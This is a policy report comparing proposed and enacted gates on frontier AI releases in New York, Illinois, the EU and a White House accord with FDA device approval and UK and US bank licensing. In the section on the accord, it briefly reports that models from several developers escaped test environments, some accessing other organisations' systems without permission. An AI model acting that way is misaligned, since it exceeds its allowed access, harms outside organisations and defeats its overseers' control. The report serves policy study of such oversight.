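New York came close to banning the release of dangerous models. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order that could have stopped a release. Developers would still have judged their own models first, without the kind of approval that drugs need, but the state could have gone to court over the danger a model posed as well as over a missing document or a broken promise.

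The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the ban and replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's SB 53. In 2024 California's Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban.

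The amended Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It is stricter in some respects. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting duties without new legislation.

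Under one provision, which has the form of a deployment gate, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York "without having a current disclosure statement filed with the office". In the New York State Senate's text, the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must also pay its share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, compared with about $1.4 million in daily revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company could meet this requirement without having tested its model. The office may ask for more information in the statement, but the Act gives it no express power to reject a company because its model is dangerous.

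Illinois requires an independent audit, a requirement that New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require an independent audit of frontier developers. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

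The auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework was strict enough. Audits are annual, so a company could release several models between them. The auditor can describe a violation, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Carahsoft, a technology vendor that summarises such laws for its customers, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

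Illinois also has a filing requirement like New York's, starting in January 2027. Its duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three states' laws similar enough to amount to a national standard, since the same developers operate in all three, though it would be a standard for disclosure.

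### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in another way.

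The safety chapter requires signatories to have a gate. A signatory must write down in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally with measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and with a margin for error. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risks again. By contrast, a framework that never forbids anything would satisfy SB 53, provided the company described its approach and followed it.

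The company still sets the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. It explains that decision in a model report, which it gives to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not have to wait for a reply. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late. It also has to send the office any change to its framework within five business days, so the office would probably learn of a loosened rule sooner than the public would in California.

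The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces the fines in the table, up to $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. No other instrument in the table lets a public authority remove a model because of the danger it poses. But the Commission has to find the problem and justify acting on it, usually after people have started using the model, whereas a drug regulator can withhold its consent. Withdrawal would also come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights.

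### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

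1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
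4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. In four of Anthropic's cases, the models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

The layers resemble the governance measures on which Stelling and colleagues found the industry weakest, such as internal audit, so companies that carried them out would improve on their 2025 record. None of the layers makes a release conditional on the result. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

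State law could give the accord some of the force it lacks. If a company chose to add the four layers to its published framework, SB 53 would require it to follow them until it changed the framework again.

### Proposals for a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

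*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a testing plan under which government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block the model's commercial release, as well as its training or use inside the company. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and evaluators based inside the company would have roughly the same access as an employee.

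Amodei's outline would move the decision out of the company, which no American law does now. It would also cover internal deployment, where state laws require a company only to follow its own framework and send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which was Londoño's complaint about the June 2026 export controls. The outline does not define what is unacceptable or specify who has the burden of proof. Since current tests are often inconclusive, who has that burden could matter more than who has the power to decide.

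Amodei wants a law because he thinks voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its promise to pause.

### A fixed waiting period

Amodei suggests that developers should have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. This speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

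A waiting period limits how often a developer can use one model to help build the next. If a developer takes T days to build a model with the previous one's help, and must then wait w days before the new model can help with its successor, it can complete at most 365 / (T + w) cycles a year. If T is 120, a 90-day wait reduces this maximum from about 3.0 to 1.7. If AI speeds up research so much that T falls to 30, the same wait reduces it from about 12 to 3. However small T becomes, the developer cannot exceed 365 / w cycles a year, which is about 4 with a 90-day wait, 6 with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. The rule therefore has its largest effect when research is fastest and people have the least time to notice a problem.

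It does not limit how much better each new model is. A developer might respond by making fewer and larger jumps, or keep using its older models for research during the wait. Somebody also has to decide when a model is finished and whether its capabilities are "significantly greater". Otherwise, a company could present a large advance as several small ones.

A waiting period alone is also a weak gate, because the developer does not have to show anything. After a 90-day wait, a dangerous model becomes available just as a safe one does. The delay is useful if testers examine the model during it and someone has the power to extend it to block the release.

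### Objections

Industry groups objected to the original RAISE Act. In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance Association argues that developers cannot foresee every harm, that the Act would create a bureaucracy that distracts them from real safety work, and that companies would withhold advanced models from New York. The first objection has some force against a ban on unreasonable risk, since a developer might not know whether it was breaking the law. It has less force against the amended Act, which mainly requires a company to do what it has promised. As for the third, a company could withhold models from one state more easily than from three, or from the whole country.

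Delay is a more serious drawback of letting a regulator block releases. The regulator would hold back some safe models, and their users would lose the benefits in the meantime. Those users include people who defend computer systems, and Amodei himself expects AI to be among the best tools against careless or malicious uses of AI. Delay from the proposed waiting period would cause less harm because the rule restricts only the use of a model to build its successors.

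Others suspect that the rules would favour the company proposing them. *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), published on the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, asks who stands to benefit most. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller firms. If testing and audits cost an illustrative $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent of it, and one with $100 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. A limit on the whole industry's pace could also protect whichever company was ahead, but a waiting period for unusually capable models would restrict that company first.

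In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written about an earlier version of Amodei's plan, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and above all to giving so much influence to the head of the company that is winning the race. Because this objection is about who should decide, a public regulator would partly meet it, provided that the companies did not also write the regulator's standards.

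The regulator would need people who could judge the evidence. Without enough of them, it would either approve models it had not understood or hold up models that were safe. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs more capacity for evaluation even to verify what companies disclose under SB 53, and deciding whether to block a model would require still more. The companies compete for the same experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on the report, one has since joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Licensed private testers could fill part of the gap, but they would need supervision too.

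The last objection is that China would catch up while American companies waited. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The domestic gate would then depend on this foreign policy working for years. If China got around some of the controls, each 90-day wait would reduce any lead American companies had, and pressure to waive the rule would grow.

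Congress may take up these questions in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation and that enough Republicans were unlikely to vote to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

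## What must a medical device maker show at each stage of use?

In the United States, the maker of a high-risk medical device has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing the device on patients and again before selling it. If the review before sale takes longer than planned, the device stays off the market until the FDA finishes. Most devices are less risky and take shorter routes to market, where the maker has less to prove.

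A device's route to market depends mainly on its class. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and most Class I products need no review before sale. Class II devices carry more risk, and most reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. Class III is for devices that sustain life, are implanted or could cause unreasonable harm. Medical Economics (2026) gives implantable defibrillators and deep brain stimulators as examples.

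A Class III device usually goes through these stages:

| Stage | What the maker must show | Who decides | What the maker may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench and animal tests | The device works as designed and is safe enough to try in people | The maker | Apply for a trial |
| Early feasibility study | Earlier tests justify a first trial, and more of them could not answer the remaining questions | The FDA and an ethics board | Treat a few patients |
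| Pivotal trial | The results so far justify treating more people, and the trial can settle whether the device works | The FDA and an ethics board | Treat the patients in the trial plan |
| Premarket approval | There is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated purpose | The FDA | Sell it for that purpose |
| After approval | The device stays safe in ordinary use, and evidence supports any significant change | The FDA | Go on selling it, or sell the changed version |

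### From the laboratory to the first patients

Suppose a company has designed a small pump that surgeons implant to help a failing heart. The company runs dozens of pumps for months in tanks of fluid, checks that the materials are not toxic, and implants the pump in animals. It needs no FDA approval for this work, but the FDA still influences it. The NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Therapeutic Devices* (2024) warns inventors that their approval strategy may affect even early prototypes and tests, and advises them to meet the FDA early. The company can ask the FDA in writing what evidence it will want, and the FDA aims to answer within 70 days. Asking can keep the company from spending two years on the wrong test.

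To try the pump in people, the company needs an investigational device exemption, which permits a trial of an unapproved device. If the FDA doesn't object to the application within 30 days, the trial may begin. The later approval stage requires an explicit decision from the FDA. An institutional review board, the committee that protects people in research, must also agree before the trial begins. For devices that pose no significant risk, the board's agreement is enough.

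The FDA often turns down a company's first application to run a trial. Its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) covers decisions up to 30 June 2026. Of the 312 trial applications that arrived in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), the FDA approved 177 at the first attempt and turned down 65. The other 70 ended in some other way, for instance because the device posed too little risk to need the FDA's permission. Of the 65 companies that the FDA turned down, 51 revised their applications and won approval, most of them at the second attempt. Eight of the other 14 had not reapplied by June 2026, and six had reapplied once but not again after a second refusal.

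This is a binding gate, as the first section uses the term, because it delayed about a quarter of the trials on which the FDA ruled, though it seldom stopped one for good. The figures do not show how much safer the 51 revised trials were or why the 14 companies gave up.

The first trial of the pump would probably be an early feasibility study, which the FDA's *Early Feasibility Studies (EFS) Program* describes as a limited investigation of a device early in its development. Such a study generally enrolls fewer than ten patients at first, and is used only when further laboratory tests are impractical or unavailable, according to the FDA definition quoted in a trade column by Maylish (2017). The company might learn that surgeons struggle to attach the pump, and redesign the connector. Maylish adds that the study is usually not part of the final application because the design is still changing.

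A study of eight patients cannot show that a device is safe. If the pump caused a stroke in one patient in 20, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that none of the eight had one. The study can justify only a somewhat larger trial.

The history of this stage is relevant to any gate that one country applies alone. According to Endovascular Today's *The FDA EFS Program*, most early trials of blood vessel grafts in the 1990s and early 2000s started in the United States or ran there alongside foreign trials. First trials in people then moved abroad. The FDA made bringing early studies back a core goal, and the article partly credits the agency's early feasibility programme for their return. The FDA still required permission but gave companies a workable way to get it for an unfinished device.

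### The pivotal trial

The pivotal trial must supply the main evidence for approval. The company normally fixes the design, the number of patients and the definition of success before the trial starts, so that it cannot pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

Say the company enrols 300 patients with heart failure, giving the pump to half and the usual drugs to the other half. Success means surviving a year without a disabling stroke. The pump group has 120 successes among 150 patients (80 per cent), against 99 among 150 (66 per cent) in the drug group. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24. The trial is therefore good evidence that the pump helps, though the benefit might be small. With 15 patients in each group, similar success rates would not have shown whether the pump helped at all.

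The FDA can check these numbers itself. The FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* lists the rules for American trials, which cover investigational devices, the protection of participants and the work of review boards. These rules allow FDA inspectors to visit the company, the hospitals and the boards, and to copy their records. At a hospital, an inspector compares the company's reported results with the patients' medical files. If the company reported no stroke for a patient whose file contains a brain scan showing one, the inspector has found an error that the application alone could not reveal. Inspectors also check that patients consented and met the entry criteria, and that the hospital can account for every device it received.

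Inspectors write up what they find, and the hospital or company can respond. In serious cases, the FDA can disregard a site's data or bar an investigator from further trials. Inspectors see only a sample of sites and records, so they can miss isolated errors. But a company that falsifies data runs the risk that an inspector will ask for the original records. In the United States, no outsider has a comparable right to inspect the tests behind an AI system card. The closest equivalent is the compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

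### Premarket approval

The company can now apply for premarket approval, or PMA. It has to demonstrate that the device is safe and effective, and under the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* an application that lacks items on an administrative checklist goes no further. The FDA's *PMA Review Process* sets out four steps:

1. Staff check that the application is complete.
2. Specialists review the science, the regulatory questions and the company's quality system, which is how it controls design and manufacture.
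3. An advisory committee of outside experts reviews the application and makes a recommendation.
4. The FDA makes its final decision and notifies the company.

The third step is rare in practice. Of the 226 applications that the FDA took up from fiscal 2023 to 2025, only seven went to a committee. These figures also include requests for major changes to approved devices, where the change needs substantial clinical data. The FDA's own staff therefore provide the only outside scrutiny of nearly every PMA.

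By June 2026, the FDA had made 63 decisions on fiscal 2024 applications that did not go to a committee. It found eight applications, or 13 per cent, "not approvable", and companies withdrew two more. The previous year's not-approvable rate was 20 per cent. A company can supply more evidence and try again after a refusal, so here too a refusal may only delay approval.

Those 63 decisions took 320 days on average. The application was with the FDA for 171 of those days, and for the other 149 the FDA was waiting for the company to answer questions. Approval can take much longer, partly because the FDA may make more than one formal decision on an application. MedTech Dive cites figures from the investment bank BTIG that put the average time to approval at about 599 days in the first half of 2026.

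Companies help pay for these reviews, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines. It aims to decide on 90 per cent of PMAs within 180 days of its own working time, or 320 if a committee is involved, and it easily meets that goal. It also has a goal for total time, which includes the company's share. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 shows that it missed that goal for PMAs from fiscal 2023. The FDA has a reason to hurry because it depends on fees from the firms it regulates. But a company may not start selling just because the FDA has missed a deadline, so the FDA can still take the time it needs for a doubtful case.

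Under a less common route, the product development protocol, the company and the FDA agree at the outset on what the company will do to show that the device is safe and effective. Once the FDA declares the protocol completed, the device counts as approved. The early agreement offers some of the protection that the invented AI company in the first section had because it banned rule changes for a model already under review.

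### Duties after approval

Approval covers a particular design for a particular purpose. A company that changes an approved device generally has to file a supplement, and the kind of supplement depends on the size of the change. A new medical purpose that needs substantial clinical data goes through something close to a full review. A significant change to a component, the materials or the software goes through a separate procedure that takes up to 180 days. A minor change can go through a quicker procedure, in which the FDA and the company review it together. Of the 271 minor changes from fiscal 2025 that the FDA ruled on, it found 20, or 7 per cent, not approvable.

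These reviews make up much of the FDA's work on high-risk devices. *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report*, from the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, counts 41 new PMAs and 2,210 supplements in 2025. AI developers have more freedom. Google DeepMind, for example, decides for itself whether an updated model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

The company must also tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA approves some devices on the condition that the company studies them further after approval. The pivotal trial of the pump followed patients for one year, so the FDA might want to know how many pumps fail in the fifth year.

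A post-approval study lets patients have a useful device before every long-term question about it is answered. It is a weaker gate than the trial before it, because the company is already selling the device and has less reason to hurry. Patients who can get the device from any hospital may also see little point in joining a study. If the study falls behind, the FDA can withdraw its approval, but that would take away a device some patients need, possibly because of missing paperwork rather than any sign of harm. The FDA publishes each study's status, including whether its progress is adequate, so outsiders can see which companies are late.

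### The shorter routes

Emergo by UL counts 3,238 devices that went through the 510(k) route in 2025, or 79 for every new PMA. A company that uses this route has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the company has to show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough to show equivalence.

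The FDA doesn't make every manufacturer of blood-pressure cuffs prove again that the cuffs are useful, because a new device can reach the market by comparison with an older one, called its predicate. But the new device is then only as well proven as its predicate, which may itself have been compared with an earlier device, and so on back for decades. Suppose each comparison lets through a device 2 percentage points less reliable than its predicate, because the tests cannot detect so small a difference. After five such comparisons, the newest device could be 10 points less reliable than the first, though it passed the same test as all the others. Some metal-on-metal hip implants reached patients through a chain of comparisons like this.

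A novel device has no predicate, so it once had to go through premarket approval even if its risks were mild. Now a novel device that doesn't need such strict review can go through De Novo classification instead. The company must show that the general rules for all devices, sometimes with special rules for the new type, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The special rules might require a particular accuracy test or a warning on the label. If the FDA agrees, the company may sell the device, and later competitors can use it as their predicate, which gives them an easier gate to pass.

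The table gives the FDA's figures for applications that arrived in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The PMA rows leave out the few that went to an advisory committee.

| Route and fiscal year | Accepted for review | Refused | Withdrawn | Deleted | Undecided in June 2026 | Average days to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), 2024 | 3,462 | 141 | 230 | 195 | 3 | 144 |
| 510(k), 2025 | 3,867 | 143 | 229 | 157 | 98 | 141 |
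| De Novo, 2024 | 72 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 0 | 248 |
| De Novo, 2025 | 62 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 278 |
| PMA, 2024 | 64 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 320 |
| PMA, 2025 | 86 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 240 |

The FDA deletes an application when the company does not answer its questions in time. The 2025 averages may rise because the applications still open are likely to be the slow ones.

The official refusal rate for 510(k)s makes the gate look weaker than it is, because the rate excludes applications that companies withdrew or abandoned. The FDA reports that it found 95 per cent of the fiscal 2024 devices substantially equivalent, but only 83 per cent of all the applications it accepted for review ended in clearance. Some companies probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, while others may have run out of money or changed their plans. Refusal rates also vary by kind of device. In fiscal 2025 the FDA's cardiovascular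 office refused 13 per cent of the 510(k)s on which it ruled, three times the overall rate.

By the same count, only 40 per cent of the fiscal 2024 De Novo requests succeeded. Different companies apply by each route, so the gap between 40 and 83 per cent does not prove that the FDA is stricter with new types of device. But a De Novo applicant cannot rely on a predicate, and the FDA has to work out which rules would make the new type safe enough. The developer of a frontier AI model with a capability that no earlier model had is in much the same position. If a regulator adopted substantial equivalence for such models, its hardest decision would be when to refuse a comparison with an earlier model.

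### AI devices and the evidence for them

Emergo by UL reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,300 devices that use AI. They go through the same three routes as other devices, and what makers must show differs greatly between routes. A maker must show that its device is safe and effective to get a PMA, but one that used 510(k) may have shown only that its device reads stored scans about as well as an older program does. Makers using 510(k) usually have not had to show that patients do better when doctors use the device.

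The results on stored scans can also mislead. Suppose a program detects 95 per cent of the patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those without it. If half the patients in the test have the disease, about 90 per cent of its alarms are correct. If a hospital then uses it on 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, it finds 95 of them but also flags 990 people without the disease, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is correct. Its detection rate is the same, but doctors may learn to ignore its alarms. Only a study in ordinary use would show how they respond.

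AI is also hard to regulate under rules that treat each significant change as a new device, because developers may want to retrain their software several times a year. If they had to wait 141 days for a decision on each version, patients would often get an outdated one. Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, for AI and other devices. A company submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA reviews both together. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each.

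The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The 2024 edition divides the second part into how the company manages its data, retrains the software, evaluates its performance and delivers the update to users. The guidance is not binding, but the plan is. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a company can change an approved device without filing the usual supplement only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

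### Two updates to the same device

In this invented example, the FDA has cleared software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults. The change control plan lets the company retrain the software to work with new makes of X-ray machine. Each new version must pass a test on images that the company did not use for training. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate must be at least 90 per cent, and the software may wrongly flag no more than 10 per cent of healthy lungs.

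The company retrains the software on images from two new makes of machine. In the test, the software detects 285 of 300 collapsed lungs (95 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 92 to 97 per cent). It also flags 56 of 700 healthy lungs (8 per cent). Because the plan describes this kind of update and the update has passed both tests, the company records the results, revises the instructions for users and releases the new version without having to wait for the FDA.

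A requirement written this way stops a company from passing by luck on a small sample. If the company had tested the software on only 100 collapsed lungs and it had found 95, the detection rate would still have been 95 per cent. But the update would have failed, because the lower end of the interval would have been about 89 per cent.

Next the company trains the software to find lung tumours as well. The plan covers only new machines, and looking for tumours is a new medical purpose, so the company has to make a new application, however well the new version performs. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart to help companies decide which changes still need a new application.

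The company might also find the 90 per cent requirement inconvenient and want to lower it to 85. That would change the plan itself, so the company would need the FDA's agreement first. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, an AI developer can weaken its framework and publish the change afterwards.

Change control plans move part of the decision from the FDA to the company. The FDA approves the kind of change, the test and the pass mark in advance, but nobody there looks at the 285 correct detections before the update reaches hospitals, and the company might have chosen easy images. This approach could suit frontier AI, where developers also update their models often, if someone could specify adequate tests beforehand. That is fairly easy for detecting collapsed lungs, but Anthropic has concluded that it cannot specify such tests in much detail for its models' most dangerous capabilities.

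### Software that needs no review

Some medical software does not have to pass any of these gates, because the law does not count it as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain software that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), gives the agency's current interpretation of that exclusion and replaces a 2022 version.

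Software has to meet four criteria to escape review, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and other legal summaries set out:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not take the decision over.
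- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that compares a patient's prescriptions with published dosing guidelines, and shows the doctor the relevant passage, could meet all four criteria. The software for collapsed lungs fails the first, even if its output is clearly explained. An app that recommends a dose directly to patients fails the third. CITI Program, which trains researchers, advises that software for patients and carers is generally still a device.

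The fourth criterion relies on the doctor as a safeguard. The statute, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), requires that the maker intend the doctor to be able to check the recommendation. But a doctor with four minutes per patient may not check it. An AI system whose reasoning nobody can trace would have difficulty meeting this criterion, while one that gives a plausible but wrong explanation might appear to meet it.

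Covington reports that some companies and politicians, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, accused the FDA of adding conditions in its 2022 guidance that were not in the law, and so holding back new products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They found it unusual that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment.

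The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the new text, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Neither step changed the statute, and software that still counts as a device needs the same clearance or approval as before. But the FDA's reading of the four criteria determines in practice which products have to apply. By revising that reading, the FDA can let a group of products onto the market without asking their makers for more evidence.

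## What must a firm show before it may operate as a bank or financial company?

A firm that wants to open a bank must show regulators that it has enough capital, competent and honest managers, and a business that can last. Unlike the FDA, which mainly judges a product, banking regulators judge the company, and it must keep meeting their conditions for as long as it operates. In the United Kingdom, a new bank can open before it is fully set up, provided it holds no more than £50,000 of deposits in total.

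### Applying for a UK licence

Two regulators examine each application. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, considers whether the bank would be financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considers how the bank would treat customers. The PRA makes the final decision but needs the FCA's consent, so either can stop an application.

The Bank of England's *New bank authorisation process* summarises the minimum standards, called the Threshold Conditions. A bank needs adequate money, staff and systems. Its managers must have the right skills and act with integrity, its business model must be suitable, and the regulators must be able to supervise it effectively.

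Before applying, a firm can meet the regulators three times. It explains why it needs to be a bank, then presents a draft business plan, and finally defends its own estimates of how much capital and ready cash it needs. The regulators end the talks if the firm ignores their feedback. The firm can still apply, knowing what they are likely to object to.

In its application, the firm names at least a chair, a chief executive and one other executive, whom the regulators may interview. The regulators also check who owns the firm and where the owners' money came from. To prove that it has the capital, the firm can supply an auditor's confirmation, or a bank statement backed by company records. It must also plan how it would close, because the regulators accept that some banks will fail and want them to fail in an orderly way.

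By law the regulators have six months to decide on a complete application and 12 months on an incomplete one. A bill introduced in 2026 would cut these limits to four and ten months, according to Linklaters. The PRA already reports its performance against the shorter limits.

Few firms apply to become banks or other deposit-takers. The PRA's *Accountability of the Prudential Regulation Authority for delivery of the Secondary Competitiveness* (2026) reports that the regulator closed seven such applications in the 2024/25 financial year. It approved five, and the other two firms withdrew. The median case took 344 days. In 2025/26, it closed only two applications, with one approved and one withdrawn. The PRA's *Authorisations Performance Report 2026/27* shows none closed between March and May 2026.

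The PRA refused no firms in either year, but the figures leave out firms that gave up after a discouraging meeting, so they do not show that the gate is easy to pass.

The FCA alone licenses most financial firms that do not take deposits, and it too can be slow. In the first three months of 2026, by its own figures, the FCA took a median of 209 days to decide on new wholesale firms, which mainly serve professional clients.

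### Mobilisation

A new bank can get stuck because investors hesitate to pay for a bank that has no licence, while regulators will not license one that has no money. Mobilisation is an optional stage that eases this problem. The firm becomes an authorised bank, which helps it raise money, hire staff and sign contracts with suppliers, but it may hold only £50,000 of deposits until it has finished its preparations. The Bank of England sets out what must be ready at each end:

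| Area | To enter mobilisation | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Complete | Complete |
| Capital | Enough for the mobilisation period | Enough for the first 12 months of planned operation |
| Leadership | Chair, chief executive and one other executive | All key senior managers, and normally at least two independent directors |
| Risk controls | Nearly final, with the necessary controls working | Complete |
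| Computer systems | An outline of how the bank will build and test them | Complete |
| Policies and procedures | A plan for writing them | Complete |
| Plans for a crisis | Nearly final | Complete, with a credible way to close while still solvent |

The bank can leave work on its computer systems until later, but it must have capital and a chief executive from the start. The regulators can accept the unfinished parts because, if the bank collapsed during mobilisation, its depositors could lose at most £50,000 in total, which deposit insurance would normally cover.

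On entry, the regulators give the bank a list of things to finish. The bank sends the regulators progress reports and monthly board papers, and its board approves documents showing that each item is done. The regulators can add to the list if they find a new problem, such as weak governance.

Mobilisation should last no more than 12 months. The bank must apply to leave at least three months before the limit, because the regulators usually need that long to decide, so it has about nine months for the work. The Bank of England has found that new banks often underestimate how long they will need, especially for computer systems. If the regulators approve the application, they remove the cap and the bank can trade fully. If the bank cannot finish, the regulators may take away its authorisation, or the bank may give up, as Bank North did in 2022.

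A firm can stay in mobilisation past the time limit. Revolut, a financial technology company, applied for a UK licence in 2021, entered mobilisation in July 2024 and left about 20 months later, in March 2026. It already had 13 million UK customers (Revolut, 2026), so the cap came to less than half a penny each. They could keep using their accounts because a separate Revolut company, licensed to issue electronic money, provided them. The gate therefore held back insured deposits and the bank's planned lending, but not the existing business.

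A bank can also pass the final check without meeting the requirement. In one enforcement case, the PRA found that a firm had left mobilisation with too little capital and had repeatedly misled it about the shortfall.

### Two gates in the United States

An American bank usually needs a charter from one authority and deposit insurance from another. Revolut, for example, applied for a charter in March 2026 to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters national banks. The OCC gave preliminary conditional approval on 2 September in *Corporate Decision #1390* (2026). Before it could open, Revolut had to complete its preparations, pass an examination and obtain insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which was still reviewing its application. Its parent companies also needed the Federal Reserve's permission to own a bank.

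Before it can open, the bank must raise at least $95 million, have an independent expert test its electronic security, and get the OCC to agree to the design of its computer systems. The approval lapses if the bank has not raised the capital within 12 months or opened within 18. A UK bank in mobilisation may do limited business while it finishes similar work, whereas a US bank may not do any.

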